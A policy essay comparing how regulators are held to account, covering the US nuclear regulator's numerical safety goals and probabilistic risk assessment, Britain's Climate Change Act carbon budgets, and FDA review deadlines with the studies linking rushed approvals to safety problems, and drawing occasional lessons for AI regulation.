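In March 2023 the FPC recommended that the Pensions Regulator set a minimum level of resilience for LDI funds, enough to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points on top of what they needed for ordinary market movements. The regulator issued guidance to that effect in April. The FPC also recommended that the regulator take financial stability into account in its work from then on. A standard like the 2.5-point one could have been set in 2018. A supervisor can check a fund against it, and an MP can ask how many funds fall short, although it doesn't measure the stability of the whole system.

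## The US nuclear regulator's numerical safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, put numbers on how safe a nuclear power station should be. Britain's Financial Policy Committee has never stated how stable the financial system must be, although the disasters it deals with are less rare. The President appoints the NRC's five commissioners to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. Congress requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but has never defined the phrase, so the commissioners set the goal themselves.

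### How safe is safe enough

Early regulators imagined severe accidents, made cautious assumptions about them, and required several independent layers of protection, an approach known as defence in depth. They did not estimate how much risk a reactor posed. No method for calculating the remaining risk existed until the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to Hossein Nourbakhsh's NRC history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

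In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Two months later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts who review the work of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended numerical safety goals, and in 1980 it drafted a trial set. The NRC held workshops with the industry and public interest groups, tried out one version for two years, and adopted the final Safety Goal Policy Statement in August 1986.

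The statement has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. "Significant" is almost as vague as "adequate", so the commissioners added two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
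- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The NRC puts the ordinary risk of accidental death in the United States at about 5 in 10,000 a year. One thousandth of that gives a limit of 5 in 10 million a year. The ordinary risk of dying of cancer is about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the same calculation gives a limit of 2 in a million a year.

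The background rates come from death statistics, but the 0.1 per cent figure is a value judgement. Many in the industry wanted 1 per cent. The commissioners thought 0.1 per cent was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. They added that a plant that exceeded this figure would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk.

Both objectives concern the risk to one person, so they do not become stricter when more people live nearby. They also do not cover lost land. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, although radiation caused no prompt deaths. NRC staff had raised the issue of contaminated land in 1997 and 2000, but the commissioners declined to add a goal for it. After Fukushima, they chose only to update their guidance on costs and benefits. The trial version also left out sabotage because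 the NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk. That gap would matter more for AI, where deliberate misuse is a central worry.

### From deaths to damaged reactors

To estimate deaths, analysts have to model the weather, the evacuation and the medical effects of radiation around each site. NRC staff therefore mostly use two substitute measures that depend on the reactor itself. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to break up, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

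A plant that meets the second figure also meets the first health objective, as long as a large early release would kill fewer than one in 20 of the people within a mile. If a release killed one in 20 and happened once in 100,000 years, each person within that mile would face a risk of death of 5 in 10 million a year, which is exactly the limit.

An earlier substitute, proposed in the 1986 statement, was that any "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but the statement didn't define the term. Staff spent years looking for a definition and reported in 1993 that any they chose would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The commissioners let them stop. If they had adopted one, the technical definition would have tightened national policy without anyone deciding to do so.

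### Estimating an accident from its parts

Probabilistic risk assessment uses the observed frequency of smaller failures to estimate how often a rare accident will happen. Analysts start with something that can go wrong and ask, one system at a time, whether the plant's defences would work. The possible answers form the branches of an event tree. The analysts multiply the probabilities along each branch and add the results for the branches that end in core damage.

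A hypothetical plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years. The fuel stays hot after the reactor shuts down, so the plant still needs electricity to pump water over it. It has two emergency diesel generators, and both fail to start in 1 outage in 200. If at least one starts, the electric pumps still fail to cool the core 1 time in 10,000. If neither starts, a pump driven by the reactor's steam must cool the core until engineers restore power, and it fails 1 time in 10.

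| Diesel generators | Cooling | Result | Times per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one starts | Electric pumps work | Safe | about 49,745 |
| At least one starts | Electric pumps fail | Core damage | 5 |
| Both fail | Steam-driven pump works | Safe | 225 |
| Both fail | Steam-driven pump fails | Core damage | 25 |

Loss of grid power would therefore lead to core damage 30 times in a million years, or about once in 33,000 years. If the containment building then failed early in one case in ten, a large early release would follow 3 times in a million years. A full assessment repeats this for pipe breaks, fires, floods, earthquakes and operators' mistakes, and the NRC compares the total frequency of core damage with 1 in 10,000 a year.

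The least certain number in this example is the 1 in 200 chance that both generators fail. Suppose each generator fails to start once in 20 attempts. If the failures were independent, both would fail once in 400 attempts. But two generators may share bad fuel, a careless mechanic or a basement that floods. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators. The analyst has to judge how much to add for shared causes, and leaving them out would cut the total from 30 to about 17.5.

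Small differences in method can greatly change the estimated risk. An older critique by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, pointed to Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah. After recalculating, they found it was only twice as likely. The ACRS had warned in 1987 that the methods dealt mainly with a plant's design and took little account of how well people ran it.

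### What 95 reactors can reveal

The United States has about 95 working reactors. If each exactly met the core damage goal, the fleet would have 95 × 1/10,000 = 0.0095 core damage accidents a year, or one every 105 years, and a large early release about once every 1,050 years.

A commissioner serving a full five-year term would then have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no core damage. If the reactors were really ten times as dangerous as the goal allows, that chance would still be 62 per cent. The fleet would have to run for about 315 years without core damage, far longer than any commissioner's term, before anyone could conclude from its record alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that it met the goal.

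Researchers have compared predictions with actual accidents, and the early predictions look too optimistic. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The Three Mile Island accident came four years later, when American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a core melt by then would have been less than 1 in 40.

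In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Minarick and Kukielka, analysts working for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviewed reports of incidents at American plants between 1969 and 1979 and estimated how close each had come to damaging a core. Adding these estimates up gave between 1.7 and 4.5 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's rate. The industry's safety institute thought this rate was far too high.

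In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), the physicist Suvrat Raju compared the nuclear industry's predictions of accident frequency with the worldwide record. He concluded that the record ruled out those predictions with high confidence, even allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between periods and regions.

His result does not show that reactors miss the NRC's goal, which is less ambitious than many of those predictions. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with severe core damage at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If reactors had just met the goal, about two such accidents would have been expected, and the chance of three or more would have been about one in three. If the true rate were one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, as some designers aim for, that chance would be about 1 in 900. Counting Fukushima's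 three damaged reactors separately makes the record look worse, although the same tsunami disabled all three. Chernobyl's design was also very different from that of any American power plant. The record is strong evidence against the most optimistic claims, but it cannot show whether today's American fleet meets the goal.

Near misses provide evidence much sooner. The NRC made the Oak Ridge method a permanent programme, in which staff estimate the chance that each serious incident would have damaged the core. Incidents happen every year, so outsiders can look for a trend without waiting a century. However, these estimates come from the same kind of model as the original risk estimates.

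### What happens when a plant falls short

NRC staff use the goals mainly to judge whether plants that follow the regulations are, as a group, safe enough. The policy statement "was not a regulation", according to an NRC staff paper, and complying with it is neither required nor enough to get a licence. In 1990 the commissioners decided against making the figures binding because the estimates were too uncertain. That decision seems right, because an owner whose licence depended on a calculated figure would have a strong incentive to choose favourable assumptions, and opponents could challenge each one in court.

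The figures matter more when the NRC wants to order improvements at an existing plant. Unless adequate protection requires the change, the NRC must show that it would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. Staff treat a cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 as clearly substantial, and smaller cuts may qualify. A plant that already meets the goal cannot achieve a cut that large. The goals therefore also limit how much extra safety the NRC can demand, which gives owners some protection against a regulator concerned only with accidents.

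A plant that exceeds 1 in 10,000 does not have to close, and nobody has to explain the excess in a public letter. If the plant's owner uses a risk assessment to support a request to change its licence, the NRC expects the change to lower the plant's risk or leave it the same. The NRC can order a plant to fix a problem or shut down if it finds that the public lacks adequate protection, but it makes that judgement about the particular plant, separately from the 1 in 10,000 figure.

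In 1990 the commissioners noted that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required, and acknowledged that the regulations might be too strict. When the industry aimed for a core damage rate of 1 in 100,000 in new designs, the commissioners applauded the target but refused to make it a requirement. The policy statement has not changed since 1986.

### Who checks the NRC

Neither the accident record nor the calculated risk can show whether the NRC is doing well, so outsiders have to look at how it works. Congress made the ACRS a permanent statutory committee in 1957. It has up to 15 members, who read the technical case for a reactor, question the staff and publish their conclusions. The commissioners appoint the members and do not have to follow their advice, but the advice can change decisions. In 1987 the committee called the staff's plan for using the safety goals unsuitable,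 and the commissioners told the staff to rewrite it along the lines the committee had suggested. After Fukushima, most members wanted the NRC to explore broader changes to how it treated economic damage, but the commissioners chose a narrower option.

The Inspector General investigates the NRC itself. The President appoints the Inspector General, the commissioners cannot block an investigation, and the findings go to Congress. One investigation concerned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where NRC staff suspected cracks in 2001. They wanted the owner to shut the reactor for inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. NRC analysts later estimated a chance of about 6 in 1,000 that the plant's condition would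 have led to core damage. The Inspector General concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision, but the NRC's chairman disputed this.

Congress also receives an annual report on "abnormal occurrences", events that the NRC considers significant for public health or safety. In most years, nearly all have been medical errors, such as giving patients the wrong dose of radiation. The NRC separately tells Congress how many near misses, such as Davis-Besse, carried at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage. These reports give legislators something to ask about every year, but the NRC itself classifies the events and calculates the risks.

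### The 2025 order

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Trump accused the NRC of protecting Americans from the most remote risks without proper regard for the harm this did them. He pointed out that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order requires the NRC to make a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing reactor running. It also gives the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, partly to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The order does not change the 1986 safety goals.

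The White House promised that the orders signed that day would not remove any commissioner, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. But Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, the following month.

Licensing has since become faster. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) lists the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, 18 licence renewals, and one renewal review that took less than 12 months. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that new hearing rules, published on 3 November 2026, set strict deadlines for resolving challenges to a licence.

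In July 2026 the NRC reaffirmed its radiation model despite Trump's criticism of it. Under this model, harm rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is completely safe. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that little new evidence had appeared since the NRC reached the same conclusion in 2021. But *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the NRC also proposed to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable".

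Several other changes would leave the NRC with fewer people to carry out checks. Its staff have proposed cutting annualised inspection hours from 2,018 to 1,245, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. The NRC has been losing staff unusually fast, and the White House's proposed 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more posts. "The people that we’ve lost are the very senior, most experienced folks," Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May, quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

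On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule reducing the role of the ACRS to what the law requires. The committee, which has had nine members over the past year, must keep at least seven. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or examine the NRC's safety research every three years. It would also lose its right to propose a new regulation and receive a response within 90 days, which was its closest equivalent to an act-or-explain power. The NRC estimates that the rule will save $16.1 million in total, or roughly $390,000 a year by one of its measures. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the rule will let the committee's experts concentrate on new and important safety questions. It takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

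Some of this may be sensible, since a rule that makes plants slightly safer at great expense is hard to defend if they are already much safer than the goals require. But people can see within 18 months whether the NRC has met a licensing deadline, while the harm from a careless review may not appear for decades. Pressure to meet deadlines therefore makes it more important that commissioners have inspectors and advisers who can tell them about that harm.

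The NRC's new licensing route for reactors, known as Part 53, also makes comparison harder. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk assessment is more important under Part 53 than under the older rules, but applicants propose their own overall measures of risk and the accompanying limits. The NRC must find the measures acceptable, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). This flexibility makes technical sense because "core damage" means little in a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. But if every design comes with its own measure, legislators will find it harder to compare plants or add up the risks for the whole fleet.

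## Britain's Climate Change Act and the duty to explain a missed carbon budget

Statisticians can estimate a country's greenhouse gas emissions every year, so outsiders can check a climate target far sooner than a limit on reactor accidents. Parliament relied on this when it passed the *Climate Change Act 2008*. The Act sets a target for the government itself and created an independent Climate Change Committee, which publishes a report each year on whether ministers are likely to meet the target. Ministers have to answer the report in Parliament, but the Committee does not regulate anyone and cannot give orders.

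### A target for 2050 and a budget every five years

Section 1 requires the Secretary of State, in practice the energy secretary, to ensure that Britain's net emissions in 2050 are at least 100 per cent below their 1990 level. Under this "net zero" target, forests or machines must remove as much from the air as the country still emits. The original figure was 80 per cent, and ministers raised it in 2019. A minister can change it again by order, but only in response to significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy, not because of the cost of meeting the target. The minister must also obtain the Committee's advice and publish reasons for departing from it, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the order.

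Because 2050 is so far off, the Act requires ministers to set a series of carbon budgets, each capping the country's total net emissions over five years. They must set each budget about twelve years before it starts. The figures below are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other gases by how much they warm the planet.

| Budget | Years | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
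| First | 2008–12 | 3,018 | Met by about 1 per cent |
| Second | 2013–17 | 2,782 | Met by about 14 per cent |
| Third | 2018–22 | 2,544 | Met by about 15 per cent |
| Fourth | 2023–27 | 1,950 | On track |
| Fifth | 2028–32 | 1,725 | Not yet begun |
| Sixth | 2033–37 | 965 | Not yet begun |
| Seventh | 2038–42 | 535 | Not yet begun |

The last two limits are even stricter than they look because they include Britain's share of emissions from international flights and shipping, which the earlier limits left out.

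The Committee advises on the level of each budget. ECIU's *Analysis*, a briefing by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, notes that ministers can set a higher or lower level. If they do, section 9 requires them to publish their reasons. For the seventh budget, Ed Miliband, then energy secretary, proposed the 535 million tonnes that the Committee had advised, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*. Parliament's scrutiny of the budgets has been uneven. The sixth went through a small committee of MPs without a full debate in the Commons.

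Under sections 13 and 14, ministers must prepare policies that they consider will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets, and must lay those policies before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable after setting a new budget.

### What ministers must do after a miss

The energy secretary must give Parliament a statement of each year's emissions by 31 March of the second year afterwards, so the figures for 2025 are due by March 2027. A final statement for the whole five years is due by 31 May of the second year after the budget period ends. If emissions exceed the budget, section 18 requires the secretary to explain why in the final statement. Under section 19, the secretary must then set out proposals to compensate for the excess in later periods, in a separate report due as soon as reasonably practicable.

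Ministers have little room to redefine a miss as a success. They may borrow up to 1 per cent of the next budget, but under section 21 they cannot alter a budget once its period has ended. They must also count emissions in line with international reporting practice.

The minister writes the explanation, much as the Governor of the Bank of England writes his own inflation letter. But this duty is in statute, so a minister cannot drop it without new legislation. By 15 July of the same year, about six weeks after the minister's deadline, the Committee must also publish its own view of how the country met or missed the budget. This gives Parliament a second opinion from people with no reason to protect the minister.

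No minister has had to explain a missed budget under section 18, because Britain has met every budget that has ended so far. The Act sets no penalty for a miss, and section 19 sets no deadline for the compensating cuts.

### The Committee's members and money

Schedule 1 to the *Climate Change Act 2008* gives the Committee on Climate Change a chair and five to eight other members. The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland appoint them jointly, and must consider whether the members between them know enough about subjects such as climate science, economic forecasting, energy supply and business competitiveness. The governments can remove a member for six months' unexplained absence, for bankruptcy, or for being "unable or unfit" in their opinion. The last ground leaves them some latitude. They can also give the Committee directions on how it works, but section 42 bars them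 from dictating the content of any advice or report.

The Committee's funding is less secure. Section 40 lets the governments pay it grants of whatever size, and on whatever conditions, they think fit, so it would fail the budget part of Tucker's test of independence. It has a secretariat of around 60, according to a UK government recruitment notice. *Climate change advice under threat, report finds* (Research Professional News, 2018) reported a warning from three academics, Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan, that lost funding and slow recruitment of experts could undermine the Committee's work. Appointments later became even slower. After Lord Deben's term as chair ended in June 2023, the Committee had only an interim chair for about two years. A government could therefore weaken the Committee without dismissing anyone, by cutting its grant or delaying appointments.

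### What became of one recommendation

The Committee reports on progress every year under section 36, usually by the end of June. Section 37 requires the government to lay before Parliament "a response to the points raised" by 15 October, unless ministers extend the deadline by order. This is looser than an act-or-explain rule, because ministers do not have to accept each recommendation or give reasons for refusing it.

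In 2025 the Committee's first priority was to make electricity cheaper. Britain funds some social and environmental policies through charges on electricity bills, which make heat pumps more expensive to run and discourage people from giving up gas boilers. The UK government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025), published on 29 October, agreed that ministers needed to address the gap between electricity and gas prices. It listed help for heavy industry and home insulation, but on the charges it said, "We will set out our plans in due course."

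An MP reading that in October could not have told whether the government had accepted the recommendation. The answer came a month later in the Budget. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, moved three-quarters of the household cost of an old renewable energy subsidy from bills to general taxation for three years from April 2026. She also ended the Energy Company Obligation, a scheme that energy suppliers had funded through bills.

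The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) said the government had removed some of the charges, but not enough to persuade many households and businesses to switch, and again put cheaper electricity at the top of its list. According to the report, the scheme Reeves had closed accounted for about a third of heat pump installations in existing homes over the previous three years, so acting on one piece of advice had set back another. In November 2026 the House of Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, or ESNZ Committee, called on the government to publish a national electrification strategy immediately and criticised its failures to act on the Climate Change Committee's recommendations.

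The reply was vague and the policy incomplete, but the same experts returned to the recommendation a year later with figures, and MPs then took it up.

### What the High Court could order

The strongest enforcement so far has come from the duty to plan. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the government's Net Zero Strategy of 2021 under sections 13 and 14, and Mr Justice Holgate ruled in their favour in July 2022. The policies that officials had quantified would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the sixth budget. But officials had not shown the minister how much each policy would contribute, so he could not properly judge whether the remaining cuts would be achieved. The published strategy did not give Parliament those figures either. The judge ordered a new report by the end of March 2023. He rejected the argument that the quantified policies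 had to add up to 100 per cent, because ministers may rely partly on judgement.

The replacement plan also failed in court, where Mr Justice Sheldon upheld four of the groups' five grounds against it in May 2024. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary who approved it, had assumed that every policy would deliver its full emissions cuts, and his officials had not told him enough about the risk that some would fall short. The judge gave the government a year to write another plan, a deadline later extended to October 2025. Labour won an election after the ruling, so Miliband had to correct the Conservatives' plan.

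In both cases the court examined how ministers had reached their decision. It could declare a plan unlawful and make them decide again by a fixed date with proper information, but it could not order them to ban gas boilers or tell them how much risk of failure to accept. Labour's October 2025 plan projects slower emissions cuts in transport and buildings than the plan it replaced. The Climate Change Committee attributes this partly to slow earlier progress and partly to less ambitious policy. The litigation did not make the government's plans stricter, though it may have made them more realistic.

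No court has had to deal with a missed budget. Section 4 requires the minister to "ensure" that the country stays within its limit, so a court could probably declare a breach. It would probably not order anything more, since the gases would already be in the air and the Act provides its own remedy, an explanation and new proposals. Campaigners were able to enforce the planning duty more usefully because they did not have to wait to see whether a budget was met.

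### Whether politicians listen

*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examines every mention of the Committee in the UK Parliament's proceedings from 2008 to 2018. It found that politicians from all the major parties used the Committee's analysis, and that the Committee's influence grew over the decade. The Committee affected debates on energy policy and spending on flood defences as well as carbon budgets. Most politicians supported it and used its work to hold the government to account and press for more ambitious policy.

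Averchenkova and colleagues also considered whether ministers cite expert advice to justify what they have already decided, and found little evidence that they do. They describe the Committee mainly as a "knowledge broker", a trusted source of information, though they say it occasionally promotes policies of its own.

Counting mentions in debates captures only part of the Committee's influence, because an MP can quote it against a minister without changing anything, and a minister can follow its advice without mentioning it. The count also stops in 2018, when the parties still largely agreed about climate policy. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* reports on a later study of how the Committee's advice affects government decisions, and notes that more than 40 countries now have such bodies.

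### Budgets met through luck

Emissions fall when the economy shrinks, regardless of government policy. The Committee on Climate Change, as it was then called, reported that they fell by 8.6 per cent between 2008 and 2009, after falling only slightly in the five years before the recession. Britain's emissions were only about 1 per cent below the first carbon budget, so without the recession Britain may well have missed it. The pandemic later helped Britain meet the third budget.

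Section 17 allows ministers to carry a surplus from one carbon budget forward to the next. The third budget's surplus was about 391 million tonnes, and adding all of it to the fourth would have raised that budget by a fifth. The Committee advised against this because the surplus owed much to events outside the government's control. Ministers must take its advice into account before they decide, but section 17, unlike most of the Act, does not require them to publish reasons for rejecting it.

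A budget set twelve years ahead can also become too easy. Ministers set the fourth and fifth budgets when the 2050 target was still an 80 per cent cut, and the Climate Change Committee says Britain will need to beat both to stay on course for net zero. The budgets also count only emissions produced in Britain, so closing the blast furnaces at Port Talbot, which accounted for most of the fall in industrial emissions in 2025, counts as a success even if the country then imports its steel.

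To deal with these problems, the Committee tracks more than total emissions. It also tracks sales of electric cars and vans, heat pump installations, and how much of the planned reduction has a credible policy behind it. In 2024 it found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed to meet Britain's international commitment for 2030, although the country had just met its third budget comfortably. The budget result alone would have been badly misleading. An AI regulator with a clean safety record would need a similar check.

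### Ministers who move on

Whoever has to explain a missed carbon budget will probably be able to blame several predecessors. The final statement on the seventh budget is due by 31 May 2044, almost 18 years after Miliband proposed the budget. By November 2026 he had already left the climate brief and was Foreign Secretary. Eleven people held the brief between October 2008 and July 2024, for an average of less than a year and a half each.

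Ministers already blame previous governments in their annual replies to progress reports. The UK government's *Accelerating to net zero*, Labour's reply to the 2024 progress report, described the poor position as "the inheritance of this government". That was fair, since the progress report came out two weeks after Labour took office, but the people responsible no longer had to answer for it. Yearly reports help because they can hold ministers to account while they are still in post, though they work less well in an election year.

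### A target that Parliament can repeal

The Act makes it difficult for a minister to weaken the target quietly, but any majority in Parliament can repeal it. Repeal seemed unlikely in 2008, when MPs passed the Act by 463 votes to five (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*). But the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed the seventh budget, which MPs approved by 332 votes to 94 on 24 June 2026 (Argus Media, *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042*, 2026).

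The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. Ward (2025) disputed her reasons in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. In September 2026 the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose a repeal bill that would also have abolished the Committee. According to the Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings, his party dropped it the night before. In *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, she suggests the reason was procedural, because Bowie had just become shadow energy secretary and such motions are for backbenchers. Nothing indicates that the party has changed its mind about repeal.

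The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, recommitted Britain to net zero by 2050 at the UN climate summit that November. London Business News' *‘A bunch of waffling delegates’* reported that Reform UK promised to reverse the policy. Tucker's second condition for delegating power was that public preferences should be reasonably stable, and the parties' preferences on climate policy no longer are. A single vote to repeal the Act would remove the target, the duty to explain a miss and the body that monitors progress, though MPs would at least have to vote on the record.

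Britain looks likely to meet the fourth budget, so a minister might have to explain a miss in May 2034 at the earliest, when the final statement for 2028 to 2032 is due. The next general election must take place before then, by August 2029.

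## Review deadlines at the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines are safe and effective enough to sell. Its targets are mostly for how many days a review takes. Outsiders can easily check whether the FDA meets them, but review times don't measure safety, whereas Britain's carbon budgets count the emissions that Parliament wants to cut.

### Fees in return for deadlines

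In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to review a drug, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. More than 70 per cent of new medicines went on sale abroad first, and almost 60 per cent had been available there for over a year before Americans could buy them. Patients with AIDS and other serious illnesses joined drug companies in demanding faster decisions.

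Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply to sell a drug, and the FDA uses the money to review drugs. In fiscal year 2025, the fee was about $4.3 million for applications with clinical data. In return, the FDA commits to deciding a set share of applications by a deadline and reports the results to Congress every year. American Action Forum, a think tank, describes this as an exchange of stable funding for measurable goals and public reporting.

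The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates new goals with the companies it regulates and other interested groups, as Congress requires, according to FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. The industry that pays for the reviews therefore helps write the standard Congress uses to judge them. The Bank of England, by contrast, gets its inflation target from an elected minister.

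No law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* pointed out, but an agency that kept missing them would struggle at the next renewal. The FDA can also meet a deadline without approving the drug, by sending the company a "complete response", a letter listing the faults that prevent approval.

### The current goals

The FDA aims to meet its review deadline for 90 per cent of each main type of application. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review period starts 60 days after the application arrives. The FDA then has ten months for a standard review, or six for a priority review, which it gives to drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The figures below come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* and are as of 30 September 2025.

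| Type of application | Time allowed | On time, received in 2024 | On time so far, received in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ingredient or biological product, priority | 6 months from filing | 38 of 40 | 18 of 18 |
| New ingredient or biological product, standard | 10 months from filing | 27 of 29 | 4 of 4 |
| Other new drug application, priority | 6 months | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| Other new drug application, standard | 10 months | 46 of 47 | 11 of 11 |
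| Resubmitted request for a new use | 2 or 6 months | 9 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications received in the 2024 financial year. For 2025 it was meeting eight and missing the other two because of one late decision each.

The FDA must publicly explain why it missed any goal. In its latest report, it blamed missed goals on unusually high staff losses in 2025, and its failure to recruit on a presidential hiring freeze. Some explanations are less informative. The FDA published a financial plan four months late and attributed the delay to its "commitment to providing accurate and meaningful financial projections".

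The FDA also notes in the report that the goals do not cover its monitoring of drugs' safety once they are on sale. Some of its lesser goals concern safety, such as commenting within 90 days on a company's plan for assessing its risk controls, but these too measure how quickly staff respond.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn investigated whether the deadlines had affected safety. They used records from the decades before and after 1992 to study new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that the FDA had not approved before. Once the deadlines took effect, approvals clustered in the weeks just before them. The researchers then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any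 other time.

| What happened later | Odds ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 2 in 100 drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 in 100 of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The confidence interval would be wide, from about 3 to 36 in 100, because companies withdraw very few drugs and a few cases can change the result.

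Harvard Gazette (2008) quoted Carpenter as saying that approving many drugs "right up against the deadline" might have unintended consequences for safety. But the comparison could mislead even if nobody rushed. Applications with worrying data take longer to review, so they are more likely to run up to the deadline, and the drugs are more likely to cause problems afterwards. The comparison group partly addresses this problem because it included drugs approved after the deadline, which should have been even harder cases. However, many of those drugs had gone through a second round of review with extra data, which may have made them safer.

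### The dispute over the data

As soon as the findings appeared, the FDA challenged them with its own statistics, CTV News reported. In a letter to the journal that July, Clark Nardinelli and two FDA colleagues argued that the researchers' data contained errors and that the agency's records showed no significant link. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data, repeated the analysis and maintained that the link held.

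*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a longer run of data and more measures of harm than Carpenter's earlier work. It again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers also matched drugs that were similar in other recorded ways. They associated the safety problems with tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that approaching deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when officials decide what the label should say and how to manage known risks.

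In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this study too. They said it contained several clear errors and omitted obvious confounding factors, and that after they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli and Lanthier had also written the FDA's 2008 letter, so people with a stake in the answer did much of the work on both sides. With so few withdrawals, a non-significant result also cannot rule out a substantial effect.

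Cohen, Gurun and Li, who were outside this quarrel, later studied informal deadlines in several countries. Their paper, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), reports that approvals surged in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 per cent of approvals came in December, more than twice the share that an even spread would give. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most. Cohen and colleagues attribute the pattern to "desk-clearing", in which officials hurry to meet internal benchmarks and review the last few files less strictly.

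If that explanation is right, abolishing the FDA's formal deadlines would not end the rush, because officials would still want to finish pending work before Christmas. But the explanation does make it more believable that deadlines can damage the quality of a review.

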